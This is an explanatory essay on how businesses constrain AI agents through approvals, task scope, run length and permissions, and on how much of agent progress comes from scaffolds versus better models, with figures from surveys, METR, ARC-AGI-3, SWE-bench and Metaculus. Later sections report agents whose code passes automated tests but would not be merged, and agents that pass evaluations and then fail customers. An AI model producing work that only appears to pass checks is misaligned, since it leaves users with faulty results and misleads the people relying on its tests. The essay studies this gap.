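Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the drop in approvals may only reflect people learning to change the setting, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

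The agent also limits itself by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. How well this limit works depends on the model, since the agent has to recognise when it is unsure.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably because complex tasks can take hundreds of actions and people don't want to approve each one.

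### How each limit helps

| What the company limits | Example | Why the agent becomes more dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | Only returns of delivered orders | Staff take the unusual cases, where it makes most of its mistakes |
| Length of a run | A stop after ten steps | It has fewer chances to go wrong before someone looks |
| Form of the output | A bug report or a draft memo | A person or a test can check it before anything happens |
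| Permissions | Read-only access, or refunds up to $100 | A mistake does less damage |

Under the formula for long tasks, if an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, stopping it after ten steps instead of 20 raises its chance of finishing without an error from 67% to 82%. This improves the result of the whole job only if a person then checks the work.

A company can also require approval only for steps that change its data. Two of the refund agent's 20 steps change the shop's database, so an employee who approves just those two can stop a wrong return with a tenth of the approvals needed to check every step. But the employee wouldn't see any wrong information the agent gave the customer.

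A spending limit can reduce the amount of money at risk even if the agent's accuracy stays the same. Suppose 90% of a shop's refunds average $40 and the other 10% average $400, for an overall average of $76. If the agent handles only the smaller refunds and staff handle the rest, the money passing through the agent falls by more than half, from $76 to $36 per refund request.

### Sixty refunds or a hundred

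Limiting the kinds of task an agent handles can have the largest effect. Suppose the refund agent gets 85 of every 100 cases right, including 98% of the easiest 60. On average, it makes 15 mistakes if it handles all 100 cases and 1.2 if it handles only the easiest 60. The other 13.8 mistakes come from the 40 harder cases, of which it gets only about two-thirds right.

The effect on staff depends on how long each task takes. The table assumes that an employee needs 10 minutes to handle a refund, 4 minutes to check one that the agent has prepared, and 30 minutes to sort out a wrong refund after the customer complains. It also assumes that staff make no mistakes and that their checks catch all of the agent's.

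| Arrangement, per 100 customers | Wrong refunds | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everyone | 0 | 1,000 minutes |
| Agent takes everyone | 15 | 450 minutes |
| Agent takes everyone, staff check each refund | 0 | 550 minutes |
| Agent takes the easy 60, staff take 40 | 1.2 | 436 minutes |

With these numbers, letting the agent handle every customer saves no staff time compared with restricting it, because repairs use up the time saved. The two arrangements need the same amount of staff time when a repair takes 29 minutes. If repairs are quicker than that, the unrestricted agent saves staff time, and the shop has to decide whether the saving is worth annoying 14 more customers.

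The restriction wastes some of the agent's ability. The agent would have got 26 of the 40 harder cases right, but the shop hands over all 40 because it can't tell in advance which 26 those are.

The shop also has to sort customers correctly, because a poor sorting rule can easily do more harm than a slightly worse model. If one in ten of the harder cases slips through to the agent, that adds 4 cases and about 1.4 mistakes, raising the number of wrong refunds from 1.2 to 2.6.

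A better model could eventually handle every customer at the same 2% error rate, but its error rate would have to be 7.5 times lower than the old model's, which takes about three halvings. If errors on refunds halved every 3.6 months, the pace at which METR's time horizons have been doubling, this would take between ten and eleven months. It could well take longer, because progress on tests carries over only partly to ordinary work. The shop can restrict the agent as soon as it has a workable sorting rule, but only the better model would also handle the other 40 refunds.

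### What the limits cost

Staff have to deal with every case that the agent hands back and every result that needs approval. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) describes review as the next bottleneck in programming now that AI has sped up the writing. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes) in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). That was about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. Those figures imply that the total number of pull requests rose to about two and a half times its March level. The number of reviewers is unlikely to have kept up, so either each pull request gets less human attention or software does more of the reviewing.

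The engineering work is also considerable. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their own scaffold. Two had spent months collecting and labelling examples to test their agent on. Much of this work is specific to one model. A new model can break prompts and checks tuned to the old one, so one team kept an old model running alongside the new one. A year later, IT leaders were still advising organisations to rein in agents and retest them when models change (Murphy, 2026). A tightly engineered agent may therefore be slow to benefit from a better model, because someone has to retest everything first.

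The ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people, but it doesn't prescribe every step of the work it leaves to its agent. Lyft's Nick Ung warned that an agent with too strict a script can't handle situations its developers didn't foresee (Lorica, 2026, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*). Limiting what the agent may decide, but not how it works, seems a sensible compromise where a wrong step is easy to undo.

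### Whether the limits loosened in 2026

The best-known figures suggest that companies became more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% said they let agents make some changes to live systems on the strength of automated tests alone, or were building towards doing so within a year, down from 75% in July. That 56% included 32% that already allowed it, but only for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were still building towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

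The two samples are not closely comparable. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, all of them readers or panel members who chose to take part. About 118 of the 140 August respondents had autonomous agents, which gives a margin of error of about nine points. The figure fell further among respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August sample (53%, against 44% in July) doesn't explain the overall drop.

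July may have been an unusual month. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the 157 enterprises in the previous wave allowed such changes or were working towards them. The fall to 56% could be chance. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations fully trusting automated evaluations nearly tripled between June and July, although agents that had passed them still failed customers as often as before. Companies are unlikely to have changed their minds that sharply and then back again within two months. The surveys are better evidence that a large minority of companies insist on human approval than that the number is rising or falling.

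Google's figures show AI taking over the writing of code while people continue to direct it. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, the AI-generated share of Google's new code was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and then 75%, and human developers review that code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, concludes that AI is automating parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's October 2026 article on Google DeepMind's findings reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside Google can tell how fast that share is falling. But it can't have fallen by more than 12 points, since it can't have started above 100%, and over the same period AI went from writing little of the code to writing most of it.

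Broader surveys ask different questions, so they don't form a trend.

- In July 2025, 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the survey.
- Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026*, a survey by a software vendor, found half of agent projects in production for limited uses or single departments, and 23% in use across a whole company.
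- In June 2026, Stack Overflow's survey of 1,100 technology workers found that use of agents had risen sharply in a year, but most employers still limited what they could do on their own. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports that 82% worried about their accuracy and security.
- In November 2026, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how they approve and control it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*.

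Companies' use of agents has grown faster than their trust in them. Agents do much more work than they did in 2025, but in most companies a person still approves the important parts.

Banks and utilities describe the same arrangement. Their accounts come from the companies themselves or their suppliers, and Lorica, who collected them, warns that the results deserve some scepticism. At the American utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate engineering simulations for grid planning, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS, a bank in Singapore, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. The Brazilian bank Itaú has built an internal system that controls access to models, their cost and the rules for using them.

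Suppliers' claims about how much time their agents save are hard to check. Their claim that people still make the decisions is more believable, because they would gain more by advertising an agent that needed no supervision.

The DBS example also shows why a person might be necessary. If 75 agents worked in sequence, each correct 99% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the memo, fewer than half the memos would be sound. The bank's agents presumably correct some of each other's mistakes, but having an analyst check the final memo costs little compared with a bad loan.

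### Inaccurate models or other obstacles

If companies limited their agents only because models are inaccurate, they would relax the limits soon after each release of a better model. Limits imposed because of liability, security or poor data would remain however accurate the models became.

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, more agent builders ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority (38%) than compliance (17%) or governance (3%). The interviews were more evenly split, with five teams describing mistakes that became more common as tasks became more complex, and five describing old systems and security or compliance rules that restricted what their agent could do. The study probably understates these outside obstacles, because its respondents were developers rather than lawyers and it left out any project that a legal department had stopped before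 launch.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that models could already handle more independence than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest Claude Code runs grew smoothly in length across several model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

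Neither finding rules out better models as the cause. Anthropic released new models during those months, and the curve would also be smooth if users switched to them gradually or took time to trust them. Anthropic also sells the agent it thinks people should trust more. An overhang is plausible, but these figures don't show how large it is.

Some obstacles have nothing to do with the model. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, which even a perfect agent would need permission to read. Poor data also limits accuracy. If 3% of the shop's delivery records are wrong, no model can get much more than 97% right on refunds that depend on those records. Lorica reports that the football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing old systems before it launched a support agent for fans. *'The trust problem with agentic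 AI is really a data problem'* (Hale, 2026) covers an industry report that attributes most of the distrust to data, a stronger claim than the interviews support.

The interviews suggest that companies often can't tell whether their agents are accurate enough, which fits the evidence better than either of these reasons. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review because their tests didn't cover enough of the work, and 15 had no set of test cases with known answers. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent pass its tests and then fail a customer within the past year. A better model doesn't help a company that can't judge accuracy much at first, because each new model needs its own long trial.

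This would explain why programming agents have gained independence fastest. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort. As models improve, organisations should therefore loosen limits first where work is easy to check, and much later elsewhere. The insurance agent that Pan and colleagues describe should be among the last to gain independence, because its developers learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

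## Comparing a better scaffold with a better model

A company that is unhappy with its agent can spend six months improving the scaffold or wait six months for a better model. Researchers compare the two by running one model in different scaffolds, then different models in one scaffold. If a new scaffold adds eight points to a score and new models add one point a month, the scaffold improves the score as much as about eight months of new models would.

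That conversion is valid only if the scaffold helps every model equally. A scaffold that adds 10 points to an old model might add nothing to a new one, or it might add 30. A full comparison therefore tests the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds, which few published tests do.

A general scaffold supplies tools, memory and a loop that would suit almost any task. A specialised scaffold is built around one kind of task; for example, one for refunds might run a fixed order of checks. Only specialised scaffolds narrow what the agent does, so only their gains are evidence that narrower tasks drive progress. An improvement to a general scaffold is more like a better model, because everyone who uses the model can adopt it immediately.

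### Nine months ahead on forecasting questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, has used its bot tournaments to make the most direct estimate of how many months of model progress a scaffold is worth. Its peer score measures how much better a forecast was than the other entrants' forecasts on the same question. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot that used the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month as new models came out. A good scaffold was therefore worth between 6 and 12 months of model progress, and Metaculus puts it at around nine.

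These specialised scaffolds typically split the work into research, forecasting, criticism and a final step that combined several forecasts. Winning bots called a model about 28 times per question, and the other bots about seven times. The top 15 bots spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half.

In the four tournaments before that, the choice of model had mattered most, and simple bots with a leading model had finished in the top five. Differences between scaffolds became visible only once nearly everyone had a leading model (34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey). Metaculus also found that better prompts alone could not lift a weaker model to the level of a leading one, so the nine months come on top of having a good model.

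Nine months is probably an overestimate for a typical scaffold. Metaculus picked the five best bots after seeing the results, so some of their lead was luck. The time people spent on their bots had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.08), so a company can't count on gaining nine months from a given amount of engineering. Mistakes in a scaffold can also lower scores substantially. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because its software confused units.

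A small experiment from November 2025, *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, ran several bots on 30 Metaculus questions and found that a scaffold can make a bot perform worse. A single call to GPT-5-mini with web search came closer to the human forecasters' combined prediction than the same model in a scaffold that used three researchers and averaged five forecasts. GPT-5.1, a newer and larger model, came closest of all with a single call. All three versions of the scaffold went badly wrong on the same three questions, so adding researchers did not remove the worst errors. The experiment measured agreement with the human forecasters instead of what eventually happened, so it would penalise a bot that forecast better than they did. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that scaffolds help by default.

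The result may not transfer to agents that do office work. Each forecasting question ends in a number or a few probabilities, so a bot can ask a model five times and average the answers. A refund agent can't average two answers that name different items to refund. A forecast also doesn't change anything, so a bad intermediate step does no damage if later steps outweigh it. Separately, if models improve twice as fast as they did in 2025, the gain from the same scaffold equals half as many months of model progress.

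### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

The largest recorded effect of a general scaffold comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and must work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people on their first try, and it gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as they did. People can solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

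ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% in the other scaffold, called a provider adapter, where the model keeps its private reasoning from one action to the next and the software summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

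Keeping Astra's reasoning helped far more than raising its reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard scaffold, it scored 62.7% at the highest effort setting, and that run cost more ($26,098 against $23,457). Elaborate forecasting scaffolds use extra model calls to improve accuracy, but the adapter raised the score while reducing the cost.

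Later models have the same kind of gap. The table's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and those for the other models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |

The choice of scaffold can change which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% in the standard scaffold, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by release date, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table doesn't include the scaffold, but the Fable figure presumably comes from an adapter for Anthropic's models.

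An earlier OpenAI experiment makes a rough four-way comparison possible. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model, did badly on the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

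| | Standard scaffold | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing both the scaffold and the model, from the top left of this table to the bottom right, raises the score by about 87 points. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 25 points and the new model adds 62. If the model changes first, it adds 49 and the scaffold adds 37. The better model accounts for between 57% and 71% of the gain, depending on which changes first. Sol's scores are from the public games, while Astra's are from a partly secret set on which Sol had scored only 7.8% in the standard scaffold. The model's share would probably be somewhat larger if both models had played the same games.

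The scaffold helped the better model more, even though Astra had almost reached the maximum score, so in this case the two improvements reinforced each other. Even with a good memory, Sol failed to work out many of the games. Astra could work them out, but it lost part of what it had learned whenever the scaffold discarded its reasoning. Pai and Xian's checksum agent had collapsed for a similar reason.

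None of this is evidence for narrowing, because the adapter contains nothing about the games. The adapter's effect also depends partly on the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning visible and runs them that way in its own products, so the standard scaffold runs them in conditions they weren't trained for. That may be why the adapter helped so much, while the notepad Khanal and colleagues gave their agents helped none of the agents on long tasks.

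ARC Prize told OpenAI that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes both scores, which seems right, since the official score compares models under equal conditions and the other is closer to what a customer would get. OpenAI promoted Astra with the 99.9% score, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. Comparing 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8% therefore credits the model with gains that came from the scaffold.

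Even without the adapter, new models raised scores very quickly, in a scaffold that was poorly suited to at least some of them. The best official score was 0.51% in March and 7.8% in early July. ARC Prize then listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July. The best standard score reached 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November, with Fable 5.2.

### A scaffold built for one set of games

A specialised scaffold raised Sol's score much more than OpenAI's two settings did. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a scaffold that makes a model treat each game as a physics problem. The model identifies the objects on the grid and writes the rules of the game as a program. The scaffold tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model uses the program to plan its moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35%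 on the public games, 82 points more than with the standard scaffold. OpenAI's general settings alone would have added 25 of those points.

The 95.35% score overstates the scaffold's performance. Whenever a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning and kept the higher score. They also used only the public games, which anyone can study while building a scaffold, so the gains may not carry over to other games. For example, an earlier scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

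The ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, is a better test because entrants can't see the games in advance. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the leading commercial models. ARC Prize reported that the company Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

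*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It saved the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had rejected and its reusable scripts in files, so they weren't lost when its context filled up.

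No score is available for the same model in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, but other small or open models do very badly there. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Differences between the models and the sets of games could hardly explain a gap of 70 points, so most of it probably comes from how the contest entries were built. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, none of them decisive on its own. Some of those choices improved the model itself. For example, one submission used reinforcement learning on the agent's own runs.

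This is the most effective example of narrowing. A system that only plays these games, and runs on one graphics card, scored about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the standard scaffold. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test of visual puzzles, Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The best plain commercial model had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier.

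Within weeks, a better model made the specialised scaffold unnecessary for anyone who could send their data to OpenAI and pay its prices. OpenAI published its results for Sol on 29 July, and Zeng and colleagues' figures run to the end of that month. Astra appeared at the beginning of September and scored 99.9% with a general scaffold. For a company that has to run a small model on its own machines, the specialised scaffold still added about 70 points.

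### The shrinking gap in software

Programming has a longer record. In August 2024, when OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, the test in which agents fix real software problems, it noted that scores depended heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of problems, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold that looked up relevant files and 28.3% with the best scaffold then available.

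Two months later, Anthropic ran three of its models on SWE-bench Verified in the same simple scaffold, which had little more than a command line and a file editor. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, solved 22% of the tasks. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, solved 33%, and the October version solved 49%. Newer models had more than doubled the simple agent's score in less than eight months, and the latest beat the previous record of 45% for any system, however elaborate.

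By the end of 2025, the benchmark's public leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 74.4% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. The best scaffold listed for the same model reached 79.2%. The gap between a plain scaffold and the best one had shrunk from about 26 points to five. Apollo Research had expected a gap of 33 points by January 2026, although its forecast also included gains from longer computation.

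The gap between scaffolds had nearly closed in percentage points, but it shrank much less when measured as the share of failures removed. The best scaffold removed 26% of GPT-4's failures in 2024 and 19% of Opus 4.5's in 2025. This comparison is rough because the problems were different and the weak scaffold of 2024 barely counted as an agent. Still, a five-point gain is worthwhile when a model already solves three-quarters of the problems.

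METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests for a similar gap on METR's own tasks. It compares the two commercial programming agents with METR's default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop, while Triframe adds an adviser that the agent consults before every action. Claude Code did not outperform these scaffolds with Opus 4.5, nor did Codex with GPT-5.

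That result calls for caution because METR measures horizons on tasks that an agent has to finish alone, so features that help a programmer supervise the agent can't raise its score. METR had also put considerable work into its own scaffolds. The estimates are too imprecise to detect an advantage of 20% or 30%, though one as large as the difference between successive generations of models would be easier to detect. When METR switched testing systems in January, horizons likewise changed far less than they had with new models.

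The choice among competent general scaffolds seems to have become a minor factor in programming by early 2026. These scaffolds all let the model see its earlier work and run its code. Results from the games suggest that removing either ability would still make agents perform much worse.

### What new models take over

Many people in the field expect scaffolds to lose their value as models improve. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* argues that models eventually absorb the easy improvements. Builders of early agents split work into stages partly because models couldn't handle much text at once. A model that can search, read and reason in a single run no longer needs those stages. Developers can also see which tricks work and train the next model to use them unprompted.

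Results on ARC-AGI-2 fit this argument well. In December 2025, the best scaffold, built by the company Poetiq around Gemini 3 Pro, solved 54% of the puzzles at $30 each, according to ARC Prize. The best plain commercial model, Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20 each. The scaffold therefore led by 16 points but cost about 14 times as much per puzzle. That lead lasted six months at most, because by June 2026 ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5 at 89.2%. By October, even Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, had reached 61.3%.

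The games also show which parts of the scaffold's work the models took over. Schema had to make Sol write down each game's mechanics and check them. ARC Prize found that Astra, with only its notes to rely on, invented a compact notation for the objects, their positions and its planned moves. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

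The counterargument is that scaffolds become useful again as soon as people try harder tasks. The Decoder credits scaffolds with much of the progress that saturated the first two ARC tests. Every model initially scored below 1% on the third, but within four months a specialised scaffold was adding 82 points to Sol's score. On this view, there are always some tasks that a model can do only with a scaffold, and better models just change which tasks those are.

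The record supports both claims. On any one test, new models overtook the best scaffold of the day within weeks or months, but scaffolds mattered again on the next test. However, the reply relies heavily on a family of puzzles whose designers look for tasks that current models fail. A new test of that kind will almost always leave room for a scaffold to help, whereas an employer's work doesn't get harder with each model release. Someone who wants an agent to process the same kinds of refunds next year as this year should give more weight to the SWE-bench series, where the advantage of a better scaffold shrank on a fixed set of problems.

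A better model can't replace everything a scaffold does. Training can't give a model access to reasoning that the software has deleted, although a better model can take better notes, as the rise in standard scores from 7.8% to 62.7% suggests. The refund agent will always need the customer's order history, the shop's current policy and software that rejects a card not on file. But instructions to plan first or to check every sum twice make up for weaknesses that the next model may not have. Pan and colleagues found teams whose prompts and checks broke when the model changed.

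The time it takes to build a specialised scaffold therefore matters as much as how many points it adds. Suppose new models will match the scaffold nine months after work on it begins, as the Metaculus figures would suggest. A team that needs eight months to build it gets one month of advantage, while a team that needs three weeks gets more than eight months. The advantage lasts longer if the scaffold also helps the next model, as the ARC adapter did and the forecasting scaffolds might, because the team can then switch models and keep its lead.

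## Why higher test scores do not carry over fully to real work

The SWE-bench series tracks models on a fixed set of problems that people prepared in advance. They picked bugs that an agent could fix with the files provided and used programs to mark the answers. An employer who narrows an agent's job does much the same. A rising test score therefore shows that a model has become more accurate within a restricted scope. An employer who hasn't restricted the work in the same way will usually gain less from the new model.

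### How a test narrows the task

Most test tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored automatically. The table compares the τ-bench shop with an ordinary one.

| | τ-bench shop | Ordinary shop |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One database and one written policy hold everything the agent needs | Some delivery records are wrong, and some rules exist only in an employee's head |
| Goal | The simulated customer follows a script with a known correct outcome | The customer may not have decided between a refund and an exchange |
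| Scoring | Software compares the final database with the correct one | The customer complains, perhaps weeks later |

An employer can copy some of these conditions by cleaning up the records, writing down the unwritten rules and checking totals automatically. The agent's success rate should then move closer to its test score. Much of the benefit of a better model may depend on somebody doing this work first.

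METR's original time-horizon study estimated how much these conditions matter. Its staff rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. For each extra feature, agents scored about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict.

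Within the range METR tested, messiness seems to lower an agent's success rate, but success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. The study can't show whether this holds for tasks with more than eight messiness features, which probably include much of the work that employers care about.

Training may widen the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, so developers can most easily train models on tasks that software can mark, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up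 as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming provides the best measurements of this gap because researchers can score the same work twice, once with automated tests and once by having a person judge whether the code is good enough to use. METR calls the second method holistic scoring.

METR (2025) ran an agent on 18 real software tasks from a trial with open-source developers. The agent's code passed the tests on about 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found that none of it was ready to merge into the project as it stood. The tasks were large, and the human versions changed more than 500 lines on average. METR's own staff did the reviewing, and 18 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

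A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated tests.

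The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a reason for each rejection. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard slightly easier for the agents to meet.

Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

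Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. Adjusting for the maintainers' strictness raises that 21% to a little over 31%, which leaves an average gap of 24 percentage points. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. Reviewers may also have recognised some human patches from the projects' history. If so, the 68% acceptance rate is too high and the gap is smaller than METR's estimate, but only a very large error would close it completely.

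The rejections fell into three main groups: the code didn't solve the problem, it broke something else, or it worked but was badly written. A test suite can miss all three, but it is still useful, because it rejected 44% of the attempts and seldom rejected good ones. When maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. Still, a company that merged every patch that passed would accept a lot of code its own maintainers would reject.

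Newer models improved on the maintainers' standards as well as on the tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from not passing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly code quality improved. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Sonnet 4.5 (61 patches against 63) but wrote noticeably worse code, so patches from two models with nearly the same score can require different amounts of work from a reviewer.

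The test score rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a difference of about 10 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. It is then about four points a year, with a large margin of error. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

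METR doesn't regard the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better prompts might also remove many complaints about style. A company could try both immediately by giving the agent its coding rules and a second attempt after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different in size for current models.

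### Work that needs judgment

Maintainers start with a known bug, but some research work has no agreed answer. METR included two tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the first task can give opposite impressions. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, leads with the finding that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Further down, it reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

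Both statements can be true if work can meet the bar without being useful, as a student's essay can pass without being worth publishing. On that reading, models went from clearly inadequate to roughly acceptable within a year but had not yet designed an evaluation that METR would want to use. Quoting only one finding would either hide the improvement or make the models look ready for the job.

The rate of improvement is harder to interpret because the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, unlike a time horizon, which can be measured as doubling. Experts also have to read every design, so researchers can collect far fewer scores than with automated tests. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

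A single model can show the gap between test scores and real work. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations (METR, 2026). It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

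A benchmark's designers make decisions such as how to measure success before the agent starts. A company can do the same by having a researcher set the goal and the measure, then giving the agent the experiments to run. The company can then use the model's strength in well-defined work, while the researcher remains responsible for the choices that could waste all the experiments if they are wrong.

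### The same task eight times

An average score also conceals whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") for τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one task

pass^k = p^k

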